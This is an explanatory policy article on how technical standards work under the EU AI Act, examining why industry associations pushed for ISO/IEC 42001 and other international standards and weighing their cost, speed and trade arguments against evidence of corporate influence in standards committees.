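# Why industry associations favoured ISO/IEC 42001 and other international standards for the EU AI Act

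## How do technical standards work under the AI Act, and what is ISO/IEC 42001?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk AI systems, which are systems used in ways or in products that the Act lists as posing serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI safety components for robot-assisted surgery. The Act sets out what these providers must achieve and leaves much of the detail to technical standards, documents in which expert committees specify how to do or measure something.

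The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had already published several AI standards by May 2023, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for European ones. Technology trade associations urged the EU to build on the international standards instead of writing separate ones. The standards most often at issue are ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk. The choice matters because a European standard can gain considerable legal force, even though following it is voluntary.

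### From the law to the standard

The Act follows the method of EU product safety law, in which legislation sets "essential requirements" and standards offer one way of meeting them (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024, *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*). For high-risk AI systems, these requirements are in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures.

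These requirements are broad. For example, the Act requires a risk management system but does not define its scope or methods. *Bridging legislation and innovation* gives this example; Amirifar and Collot, who wrote it, both work for the European standards bodies. A company cannot tell from the law alone whether its own procedure is good enough.

On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked two of those bodies to fill the gaps: CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. The request, the European Commission's *M/593* (2023), led to work in ten areas:

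- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after a system goes on sale
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements

The Act was still a draft at that point. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the request with one that follows the Act's final text and covers the same ten areas.

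JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. The two bodies set it up in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors but, according to the Commission, take no part in the drafting. Each standard that JTC 21 writes in response to the request must include an annex that maps its clauses to the articles of the Act and identifies any requirement the standard covers only partly.

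A finished standard has no special legal effect until the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that it first assesses the standard against the Act and, if the assessment is positive, adopts a decision to publish the reference. A European standard is harmonised once a European standards body adopts it at the Commission's request to support an EU law, even if the Commission has not yet published the reference.

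Once a harmonised standard is cited, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Under this presumption of conformity, an authority that doubts the provider's compliance has to disprove it. A provider that follows a cited standard on logging, for example, is presumed to meet the logging requirement but still has to address human oversight or accuracy separately.

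### Voluntary in law, hard to avoid in practice

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider can instead follow an ISO standard, its own internal rules or anything else, as long as it can show that the result satisfies the Act.

A provider that doesn't apply harmonised standards must show, requirement by requirement, that its own specifications meet the law. Gornet and Maxwell consider this so much harder than applying a harmonised standard that they call the standards quasi-obligatory for firms that want to stay competitive. They read the EU Court of Justice's 2012 judgment in *Fra.bo* as showing that the presumption of conformity can make a standard mandatory in effect, because every alternative takes more time and money. For certain high-risk AI systems, applying harmonised standards also lets a provider assess its own system where it would otherwise need an outside assessor.

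This evidence comes from other product sectors. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so no provider has had to decide whether to follow the standards under them. It seems fairly safe to expect that most will, since the Act gives harmonised standards the same legal advantage as older product laws do. If they do, the people who draft the standards will decide much of what compliance involves day to day, so companies have good reason to care which text the drafters start from.

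### Late standards and the new deadlines

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note updated in October 2026, records that they missed both that deadline and the new one of 31 August 2025. The August date was never very realistic, since the Commission set it in late June and Kroet (2025) had already reported for Euronews in April that CEN and CENELEC expected the work to run into 2026. In October 2025 the technical boards of both bodies adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the main drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

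By then the original start date for most high-risk obligations, 2 August 2026, was less than a year away. EU lawmakers moved it. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually goes by the name Digital Omnibus on AI and dates from 8 July 2026. It sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring;
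- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under the EU product laws in Annex I.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both. Late standards were one of several reasons for the postponement. Recital 40 of the amending law also mentions delays in issuing other guidance and setting up national authorities, and it links all these delays to a risk of significantly higher implementation costs.

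As of October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one of the standards the Commission had requested, EN 18286 on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 contains

JTC 21's international counterpart is SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI standards. As of July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and JTC 21 had 18, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. SC 42 developed ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023.

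It is a management system standard, which means that it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its policies, roles, processes and reviews, not for how a product performs. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, whatever its size. The clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions are the same as in ISO's other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already runs one of those systems can extend it to AI without starting again. (ISO calls this shared layout the "harmonized structure". It has nothing to do with harmonised standards in EU law.)

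The first three clauses deal with scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in the other seven, which ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) sets out as follows:

- Clause 4, context: the organisation determines its role towards the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, identifies who has a stake in them, and draws the boundaries of the management system.
- Clause 5, leadership: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
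- Clause 6, planning: the organisation decides which risks are acceptable, plans how to assess and treat them, sets objectives, and plans how to assess the effects of its AI systems on individuals, groups and societies.
- Clause 7, support: it provides resources and competent staff and keeps its documents in order.
- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the assessments and treatments it planned.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it monitors results, runs internal audits and reports to top management for review.
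- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects failures and removes their causes.

Annex A adds a catalogue of controls, which are measures that keep a risk in check or change it. Advisera's *What is ISO 42001?* counts 38 of them in nine sections. An organisation does not have to adopt them all. It writes a "statement of applicability" listing the controls it considers necessary and justifying what it has included and left out, and it may add controls of its own. Annex B gives guidance on applying the controls. Annexes C and D give background on typical objectives, sources of risk and use in different sectors.

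ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most of the substantive decisions to the organisation. The organisation chooses the scope of its management system, which may cover only part of a larger company, and sets its own risk criteria and AI objectives. According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and leaves organisations to combine existing frameworks, other standards and their own experience. This flexibility is sensible in a text meant for hospitals, banks and three-person start-ups alike, but it limits what anyone can infer from a company's following the standard.

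An independent certification body can audit an organisation's AI management system and certify that it meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 within the scope the organisation has declared. The certificate does not cover whether any particular AI system is accurate, secure or fair. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the auditors. DQS, which sells such audits, describes certification by an accredited body as the most widely recognised way to demonstrate conformance.

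A company could have an exemplary AI policy and still use recruitment software that selects the wrong people. Clause 5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to establish an AI policy that includes a commitment to meet applicable requirements. An auditor can check this by reading the policy and asking who has received it. The Commission's 2025 request, by contrast, calls for ways to measure the accuracy of certain AI systems "against suitably defined levels". To check that, someone has to run the system, for example on a set of CVs, and compare the outcome with a threshold.

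The AI Act needs rules both for how a provider organises its work and for how its AI systems perform. Article 17 covers the first, which made ISO/IEC 42001 a natural candidate for the quality management part of the standardisation request. The standard was not enough to cover accuracy or robustness.

### ISO/IEC 23894

The other international standard at issue, ISO/IEC 23894, is shorter than ISO/IEC 42001 and gives guidance rather than requirements. ISO and IEC published the 26-page document in February 2023. According to ISO/IEC (2023), it offers guidance on managing the risks specific to AI and on building risk management into an organisation's AI activities, and any organisation can adapt it to its own context. Explanatory notes in ISO/IEC 42001 refer to it for help with the risk work that clause 6 requires.

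ISO/IEC 23894 contains only recommendations, so auditors have no requirements against which to certify an organisation. This also makes it awkward as the sole basis for a harmonised standard on risk management, since the Commission asks in its 2025 request for "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods to assess compliance, where applicable.

### How an international standard becomes a European one

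CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, often ratify ISO or IEC texts as European standards instead of writing their own. Gornet and Maxwell report that such texts make up almost 33% of CEN's publications and 73% of CENELEC's. The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC exist to share information and avoid duplicate work.

Those figures show that adoption is routine, and advocates of international standards can fairly cite them. But they count publications on every subject CEN and CENELEC deal with, and many European standards support no EU law. They don't measure how often an ISO or IEC text has satisfied a Commission request, let alone one about fundamental rights, which Gornet and Maxwell say harmonised standards had never covered before the AI Act.

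Gornet and Maxwell describe a general rule under which existing ISO and IEC standards take precedence in harmonised standardisation unless someone can prove that they cannot meet the Commission's request, so anyone who wants a separate European text has to make the case for it. The 2025 request instead places the burden on those who want to use the international text. CEN and CENELEC may base harmonised standards wholly or partly on ISO or IEC texts, but under recital 16 they should not do so unless they can ensure compatibility with the Act's purpose and approach, including consistency with its definitions, objectives, requirements and obligations, and with EU values. European Commission slides on the first request had already made the use of ISO and IEC work subject to full alignment with EU values.

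JTC 21's terms of reference require it to consider adopting relevant international standards, including SC 42's, and to produce documents that "address European market and societal needs" and primarily support EU legislation. According to Amirifar and Collot, JTC 21 in practice adopts international standards wherever it deems them relevant, so that European and international standards diverge as little as possible.

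Both disputed texts have become European standards. CEN's version of the risk guidance, *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*, dates from February 2024. CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged on 13 March 2026, and national standards bodies had until September 2026 to make it a national standard. A European standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal, so adoption by CEN is not enough. The Commission had asked for a different text for the quality management system that Article 17 requires because, in its view, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the Act's.

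## What did each association ask for?

Business associations made three requests about the AI Act's standards. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) asked regulators to refer to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 by name. DIGITALEUROPE, Bitkom and BusinessEurope wanted European standards to follow international ones in general. A larger group, including CCIA Europe, wanted more time because the standards were late.

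These requests don't imply one another. A company can want European standards to match ISO's without having a view on whether ISO/IEC 42001 satisfies Article 17, and a later deadline helps a company whichever standard it uses.

### ICC and the named standards

In July 2025, ICC published *AI governance and standards*, a paper for governments worldwide. The paper recommends that AI regulation "should reference published standards" and gives three examples: ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 standard on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. It also calls ISO/IEC 42001 the "cornerstone" of the international AI standards.

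ICC suggests that lawmakers could refer to standards when they draft rules, or could accept conformance with a standard as sufficient to meet a legal requirement. The second option would work much like the presumption of conformity in EU law. But ICC offered it as an option for any government, and did not ask the Commission to cite ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal as the standard for Article 17.

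ICC commented directly on Europe, warning that the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC could fragment markets or create "overlapping but slightly differing technical requirements". It wanted regional standards to be compatible with ISO and IEC standards and "wherever possible identical" to them. It also acknowledged that harmonised standards give companies a clear path to the presumption of conformity, whereas ISO standards "remain voluntary in the European context" unless the European bodies recognise them.

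By then JTC 21 had been working on the Commission's request for about two years. ICC's paper is good evidence of what a global business organisation wanted in 2025, but it came too late to affect the original decision to request European standards.

### DIGITALEUROPE, 2019 to 2025

DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association for digital industries, published its first recommendations on AI standards on 30 August 2019, more than a year and a half before the Commission proposed the AI Act (DIGITALEUROPE, 2019). It argued that companies need global scale, which is "best achieved through global standards rather than regional and national ones". It pointed to work at the engineering body IEEE and at ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42.

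The association wanted the first AI standards to cover basic concepts and "management and governance practices", which fairly describes ISO/IEC 42001, published four years later. It also wanted best practices on safety, reliability, privacy, cybersecurity and transparency. It argued that standards should not be used to codify cultural norms or values and should adapt to many value systems. That position is hard to reconcile with the Commission's later condition that any ISO or IEC text used for the Act be consistent with EU values.

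On 24 July 2024 DIGITALEUROPE published *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe’s standardisation system*, which covers standards for EU product law as a whole, not just AI. It complained that the Commission's approach forced European committees to modify international standards before they could adopt them. It wrote that these changes "merely generate additional costs and barriers to global market access". It also wanted the Commission to cite finished standards within three months and to leave their technical content largely to the committees that had agreed on it.

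DIGITALEUROPE applied this argument to AI in *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (20 May 2025). It claimed that existing international standards can meet most regulatory needs, even in emerging areas such as AI and cybersecurity, and that the EU should see them "fully adopted". A footnote lists the organisations it had in mind, including ISO, IEC and IEEE, but no individual standards. DIGITALEUROPE did not mention ISO/IEC 42001 or say which existing standard would meet which requirement of the Act.

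DIGITALEUROPE's phrase "fully adopted" is ambiguous. The more natural reading is that it wanted international standards to serve as harmonised standards, because it was writing about how to meet regulatory needs, and adoption alone is not enough for that. On that reading, its request was broader than ICC's, since it covered most of what the Act requires, but less definite, since it named no specific standard. Read literally, the phrase asks only for adoption, and CEN has adopted both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894.

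In the same paper, DIGITALEUROPE wrote that AI and cybersecurity, as emerging areas, need broader consultation than established fields do, and that harmonised standards need extra care because of their legal effects. It did not explain how this fits with the claim that most of the necessary standards already exist. One possible answer is its proposal for a "modular approach", under which companies could use parts of a standard for compliance as the drafters finish them.

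Two months later, DIGITALEUROPE published a joint industry statement on "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission can set itself where suitable harmonised standards are missing. The statement again concerned the standardisation system as a whole. Its signatories wanted Europe to invest more in international collaboration "rather than reducing alignment with ISO, IEC and ITU" (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025).

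### Bitkom and BusinessEurope

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, came closest to ICC's position. In *Status and challenges in the standardization of high-risk requirements* (December 2024), it asked for "clear priority to the adoption of existing ISO standards for AI". Bitkom was writing specifically about JTC 21 and the high-risk requirements, so its request is more direct than anything in DIGITALEUROPE's general papers, but it gave no standard numbers. Bitkom probably had ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 in mind, since both existed by then, but SC 42 had also published many other AI standards.

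Bitkom also asked for more general standards. It argued that medical, automotive and IT companies tolerate different levels of error and manage risk differently, so a standard for all of them should not fix every detail. It welcomed the Commission's early involvement but complained that non-technical officials were influencing technical discussions in JTC 21 and that some experts had become reluctant to speak freely. The Commission maintains that its officials do no drafting, but they could still influence the discussions as observers.

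A later Bitkom paper, *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, proposes extending the high-risk deadlines by 24 months and using existing industry practices wherever possible when drafting standards. It also proposes fewer standardisation projects, limited to what the Act makes mandatory. Finally, it proposes that conformity assessment follow the documents of CASCO, ISO's committee on the subject. These cover how to check and certify things, so Bitkom was asking for international rules on assessment, not for ISO/IEC 42001.

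In a December 2025 consultation on reforming the EU's Standardisation Regulation, BusinessEurope, the confederation of national business federations, asked the EU to uphold "the primacy of international standards" and to avoid "any decoupling from the international scene". The request covered European standards as a whole. BusinessEurope cited the AI Act as an example of a different problem, that technical committees "end up having to make legislative decisions" because lawmakers have left political questions open. It also opposed fixed deadlines for drafting standards, partly because agreement takes longer on a topic like AI than on traditional products.

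### BSA and CCIA Europe

BSA represents software companies, and CCIA Europe is the European arm of an association of computer, communications and internet firms. Their main papers on the AI Act don't mention ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 23894.

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, BSA (2021) welcomed its focus on high-risk uses and urged policymakers to engage internationally. In detailed recommendations that August, BSA asked for obligations that were "more process and transparency-oriented, rather than a rigid set of requirements". It objected, for example, to the draft's requirement that datasets be complete and free of errors, which it considered impossible to meet. It also compared AI to a service and warned against treating it purely as a matter of product safety.

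BSA expressed the clearest preference for process in any of the associations' papers, and ISO/IEC 42001 would fit it well. But BSA was asking lawmakers to change the Act itself, not telling CEN and CENELEC which standards to use. The Commission did not send those two bodies its first request for standards until almost two years later. In July 2025, BSA addressed a different question and argued that a system's intended purpose should determine whether it counts as high-risk (BSA, 2025).

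CCIA's early requests also concerned the text of the Act. In October 2021, CCIA and nine other associations signed a letter asking for a narrower definition of AI, feasible legal requirements and a better division of duties between developers and users (CCIA, 2021). CCIA Europe then made twelve recommendations to EU negotiators in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023). They deal with general-purpose AI, prohibited uses, copyright and overlapping laws. None is about the standards for high-risk systems, and the only standards initiative CCIA Europe mentions in the paper concerns copyright management.

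BSA's 2021 recommendations and CCIA Europe's 2023 paper do not mention ISO/IEC 42001, but this is weak evidence of the associations' views because the standard was not out yet. CCIA Europe's next paper, *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), is stronger evidence. By January 2026 the standard had been out for two years, and CCIA Europe was complaining of "significant delays in delivery of relevant technical standards". It asked for fixed deadlines and did not mention ISO, though it could have done so there if it saw ISO/IEC 42001 as the obvious remedy.

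### More time

Requests for delay came from a much wider range of companies. In a *Joint Letter*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called on the Commission to delay enforcement of the high-risk rules because the standards would not be ready. CCIA Europe went further on 26 June 2025, urging European leaders to halt the Act's implementation temporarily, according to Agence Europe's *CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*.

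The Commission's November 2025 proposal offered companies more time. It contained the two start dates that later became law, but it let the Commission bring them forward. After such a decision, companies would have had six months to comply for the uses listed in Annex III and 12 months for the products covered by Annex I. CCIA Europe considered the two dates appropriate and wanted lawmakers to remove the Commission's power to bring them forward.

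In March 2026 the European Round Table for Industry (ERT), a forum of heads of large European companies, published a *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*. Its signatories wanted the postponement moved into a separate proposal so that lawmakers could pass it quickly. On 10 April fifteen associations, including BSA and CCIA Europe, signed the *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), supporting fixed deadlines and asking for further simplification. That statement contains no request about ISO standards.

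The associations largely got the delay they wanted. The amending law of July 2026 set the two dates that CCIA Europe had endorsed, giving companies 16 more months for Annex III uses and 12 more for Annex I products. Both extensions were shorter than the 24 months Bitkom had wanted.

### The June 2025 joint statement

In June 2025, 21 European business associations and startups sent a joint statement to the Commission and its AI Office. One signatory, the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic, summarised it on 30 June under the title *European Industry Calls for More Practical AI Standards*. The signatories complained that standard-setting under the Act was becoming "overly prescriptive and fragmented", which they said weighed most heavily on small firms and startups. They made three recommendations:

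- include the AI Act in the EU's wider effort to simplify its digital laws;
- postpone selected provisions until the harmonised standards and the code of practice for general-purpose AI are available;
- prioritise "international alignment, performance-based requirements", and approaches to conformity assessment that scale with size and risk.

The third recommendation, for performance-based requirements, doesn't fit well with the idea that industry simply preferred process standards. A performance-based requirement sets a result, such as a maximum error rate, and leaves the method open. ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, mostly sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work and leaves the results open. Someone who wanted only performance-based requirements would have little reason to start from it.

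The signatories may have used "performance-based" loosely to mean the opposite of "prescriptive", as people who work on standards often do. Their complaint was that standards were too prescriptive, so they may have wanted freedom to choose their methods without asking to be held to numerical thresholds. This interpretation seems more plausible, and it would explain why they saw no conflict with international alignment, since ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves a great deal to the organisation. However, a standard that set out a company's internal procedures in detail would still be too prescriptive, as would one that dictated its software design.

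BSA's 2021 recommendations were similarly mixed. They asked for more process-oriented obligations, but also for obligations to be "outcome and process-based". Bitkom asked for general standards, and DIGITALEUROPE asked for rules that don't mandate particular technologies. These associations all wanted room to decide how to comply. ISO/IEC 42001 offers that room, but a well-written performance standard could too.

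### Who the associations represent

The associations differ greatly in size and in the kinds of companies they speak for.

| Association | Members |
|---|---|
| ICC | Says it represents more than 45 million companies in over 170 countries; members include large companies, small firms, business associations and local chambers of commerce |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Says it represents over 45,000 businesses; members are global corporations and national trade associations from across Europe |
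| Bitkom | More than 2,200 companies, including over 1,000 small and medium-sized firms and over 500 start-ups; 82% have their headquarters in Germany, 8% elsewhere in Europe and 7% in the US |
| BSA | 31 companies in 2021, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce, Intel and Siemens Industry Software |
| CCIA Europe | Large, mainly American digital companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to Agence Europe |

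These groups do not divide neatly into American and European ones. The great majority of Bitkom's members are German, but it says they include "almost all global players". BSA has its headquarters in Washington, but its list includes a subsidiary of Germany's Siemens. DIGITALEUROPE admits both global corporations and national associations, so a large US company could be represented there twice, directly and through a national association.

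BSA, CCIA Europe and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU also signed the April 2026 statement together, alongside Europe's car manufacturers and a German digital economy association. A long list of signatures may therefore represent fewer separate companies than it appears to. Membership is also a poor guide to how an association arrives at its position. For example, 7% of Bitkom's members come from the US, but we can't tell from this how much those companies contributed to its request for ISO standards.

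## Do the arguments from cost and global trade hold, and whose interests do they serve?

The associations that wanted Europe to use international standards argued mainly that this would cut costs, save time and ease trade. Critics replied that a single global standard mostly helps multinationals, which also have the most influence over what ISO writes.

### Cost

The cost argument has four steps:

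1. A company that sells AI in several markets can run one set of policies, risk assessments and audits for all of them, provided those markets accept the same standard.
2. A separate European standard on the same subject forces the company to repeat some of that work in another form.
3. The repeated work gives nobody any extra protection.
4. Europe should therefore use the international standard.

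The first two steps are plausible, but the third doesn't always hold. A company that sells CV-sorting software in France and Canada might already audit its AI management every year under ISO/IEC 42001. Writing up the same audit under different headings for Europe would be duplication. But if the company also has to check, for the first time, whether the software treats rejected applicants fairly, that extra work comes from the AI Act. An international standard good enough for the Act would have to require the same check.

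The number that matters is therefore the cost of the duplicated part. The estimates in circulation cover much more than that.

For the main study, *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They ranged from startups to large corporations and public bodies, in sectors such as finance, healthcare and manufacturing. Interviews are a good way to find out what worries companies, but 23 organisations can't represent all providers. The standards were also still drafts in March 2025, so the companies were guessing what compliance would cost.

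The researchers have business ties to the subject. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Ebel also works for CertifAI, and Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an investment firm. It isn't obvious which way these ties would bias the results, since a testing company can profit from strict standards, while an investor in startups would prefer standards that are cheap to meet.

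According to *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's AI policy site, compliance through harmonised standards would cost small and medium-sized firms about €200,000 a year or more, and large companies considerably more. Implementing a single standard could take 6 to 12 months, and JTC 21 was planning about 35. Buying the documents is a small part of the cost, since Kilian and colleagues put the usual price at €100 to €300 each, or €3,500 to €10,500 for all 35.

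The joint industry statement that ERT published in March 2026 used higher figures. It cited the Commission's original impact assessment, which put the cost for a small or medium-sized firm with one high-risk AI system at up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year after that. It then used the study by Kilian and colleagues to give an initial cost of €600,000, and said this would cut such a firm's profit by 30–40%.

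According to a footnote, the higher figure is the Commission's plus compliance staff at about €100,000 a year, outside certification at more than €200,000, and 10–20% of managers' time. This mixes yearly and one-off costs. Also, €600,000 is 30–40% of a year's profit only for a firm that makes between €1.5 million and €2 million, and many startups make no profit.

All these figures describe the whole cost of compliance. A company that followed an ISO standard would still have to pay for staff, assessors and managers' time. None of these estimates compares the same company's costs under an ISO standard and a separate European one, so they don't show how much extra the European standard would cost. The signatories of the March 2026 statement wanted a delay, and they wanted products already under sectoral safety laws to follow the AI requirements through those laws instead. They didn't use the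 €600,000 figure to argue for ISO standards.

The study also supports the cost argument less than its figures alone would. Kilian and colleagues accept that many parts of the Act need "home-grown" European standards, because international ones don't fully match its aims on fundamental rights and effects on society. The remedies in *Making digital regulation work* include at least 12 more months, fewer standards and subsidies for small firms. All of these would cut costs whichever text JTC 21 started from.

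Companies could also avoid some duplication without a single standard. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (2024) proposes mapping the requirements of international standards onto those of the Act's harmonised standards. A company could then see which of its controls already meet the European requirements and which gaps remain. The maps could also help governments agree to recognise each other's compliance checks.

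Duplication is a real cost, but nobody in this debate has credibly estimated it. For a small firm, it is probably well below €600,000, since most of the costs included in that figure would remain under an ISO standard.

### Speed

ISO and IEC already had finished texts while JTC 21 was missing its deadlines, so adopting those texts looked like an easy way to save time. DIGITALEUROPE also complained about the assessment that follows drafting. It wrote that, until mid-2022, only about 19% of the standards submitted got a positive evaluation from the consultants who check them for the Commission.

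That rate is very low, but it covers every sector and a period that ended almost a year before the Commission requested any AI standards. The Commission also sometimes overrides its consultants, so the share of standards it finally cited may differ.

Adopting ISO texts would not have avoided the assessment. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards that fit European needs, but must then submit them for assessment like any other text. DIGITALEUROPE itself blamed much of the problem on the annex that links each standard to the law. For example, experts drafting this annex for a medical device standard have to consult more than 300 pages of rules and guidance. An ISO text would need the annex too, and someone in Europe would have to add it because ISO's drafters don't write for the AI Act.

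The 19% figure better supports two of DIGITALEUROPE's other proposals, which are to involve the assessors earlier and to train advisers to help technical experts with the legal annex.

The European Commission has changed the procedure for AI. It told the Ombudsman that its own staff would assess the standards, with help from its Joint Research Centre. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts using the consultants' checklist, and found problems with the level of technical detail and the way the standards fitted together. Under the checklist, tests must be reproducible and wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own risk criteria, so it would have had difficulty meeting these requirements.

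Adopting an international standard can still save drafting time where its text fits the Act. But the European standards were late partly because the timetable was short. Kilian and colleagues cite a median of 28.5 months between a request and a finished standard. The Commission's first deadline allowed about 23 months, and the drafters had little existing text to copy from.

The push to use the ISO text may even have slowed work on quality management. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of that work by more than a year. Accepting the standard without a dispute would have saved little time, because the Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17.

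### Trade

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules give the case for international standards some legal backing. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, unless those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so they fit better under the agreement's code of good practice for standards bodies. The code contains much the same duty and exception, and lists an insufficient level of protection as one reason to depart from an international standard.

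Industry associations argued that ISO and IEC have published relevant AI standards, that Europe has a duty to build on them, and that a different European text creates a trade barrier. DIGITALEUROPE complained about the cost of modifying international standards and argued that departing from them puts Europe out of step with global supply chains, especially in information and communication technology.

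The duty to use international standards "as a basis" doesn't require copying them. A European standard that keeps the useful parts of an ISO text and changes the rest can be consistent with the rule. JTC 21 did draw on international work. Corporate Europe Observatory reports, citing a progress chart from the European bodies, that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing had a high or very high degree of similarity to ISO and IEC standards.

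The rest of the argument depends on the exception. The agreement lists the protection of human health and safety among its examples of legitimate aims. It doesn't mention fundamental rights, but the list is open-ended, so the EU has a reasonable case for including them. The exception applies if the ISO text would not achieve the Act's aims. Otherwise, the EU has little justification for writing another standard.

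The trade argument therefore can't settle the dispute, because it depends on the answer to the technical question. DIGITALEUROPE seems to acknowledge this in a related context, where it wants Europe to accept specifications from international consortia "provided they meet essential requirements".

A lawful difference can still be expensive for exporters. ICC's warning about overlapping requirements that differ slightly is sensible, and it applies to European companies selling abroad as much as to American companies selling in Europe. But this is the cost argument again, with the same gap in its evidence.

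### Who gains from a single standard?

Critics argue that multinationals save the most from a single standard because they deal with the most legal systems, and that they have more say over the text because they can afford to send more people to ISO committees. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global players have an interest in keeping European standards as close as possible to international ones. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent years in standard-setting, said that international compatibility is most useful to companies operating in several jurisdictions, not to small firms.

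The point about savings is right in absolute terms, but it overlooks small exporters. If duplicated paperwork cost €50,000 a year, the expense would be negligible for Microsoft, but a firm with €1.5 million in annual profit would lose about 3% of that profit. A small company that sells software abroad from its first year can therefore want a single standard for the same reason a multinational does, while a firm that sells only in Germany gains almost nothing from it.

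Some small firms backed alignment with international standards, so support wasn't limited to Big Tech. Startups signed the June 2025 joint statement, and Bitkom has many small members. But this doesn't show that small firms in general cared much about alignment. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's joint letter, for example, asked for more time.

### Who writes the standards?

The evidence of industry influence at ISO is suggestive but thin. Corporate Europe Observatory found that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. Its only broad figures for ISO came from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. People active in both committees said SC 42 was almost entirely Big Tech, but they spoke anonymously and nobody has published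 a count.

JTC 21 doesn't publish its membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added others whom colleagues had named in posts, and a few from conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

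This list is partial and may cover less than half of the experts. The Commission put their number at more than 200, and Kilian and colleagues put it at more than 300. Corporate Europe Observatory couldn't confirm every membership. It saw no reason to expect some members to be more likely than others to advertise their role, but that seems optimistic, because consultants have a commercial reason to mention committee work on LinkedIn and civil servants have much less reason to do so.

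The share of company employees is also weak evidence of who wanted ISO standards. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, and nearly a quarter came from American ones. A headcount also doesn't show who does the drafting. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the drafting and at most five write anything. Well-staffed companies could therefore have more power than the 55% share suggests.

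National committees also matter, because the national standards bodies hold the votes in JTC 21. Industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees that Corporate Europe Observatory examined. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees.

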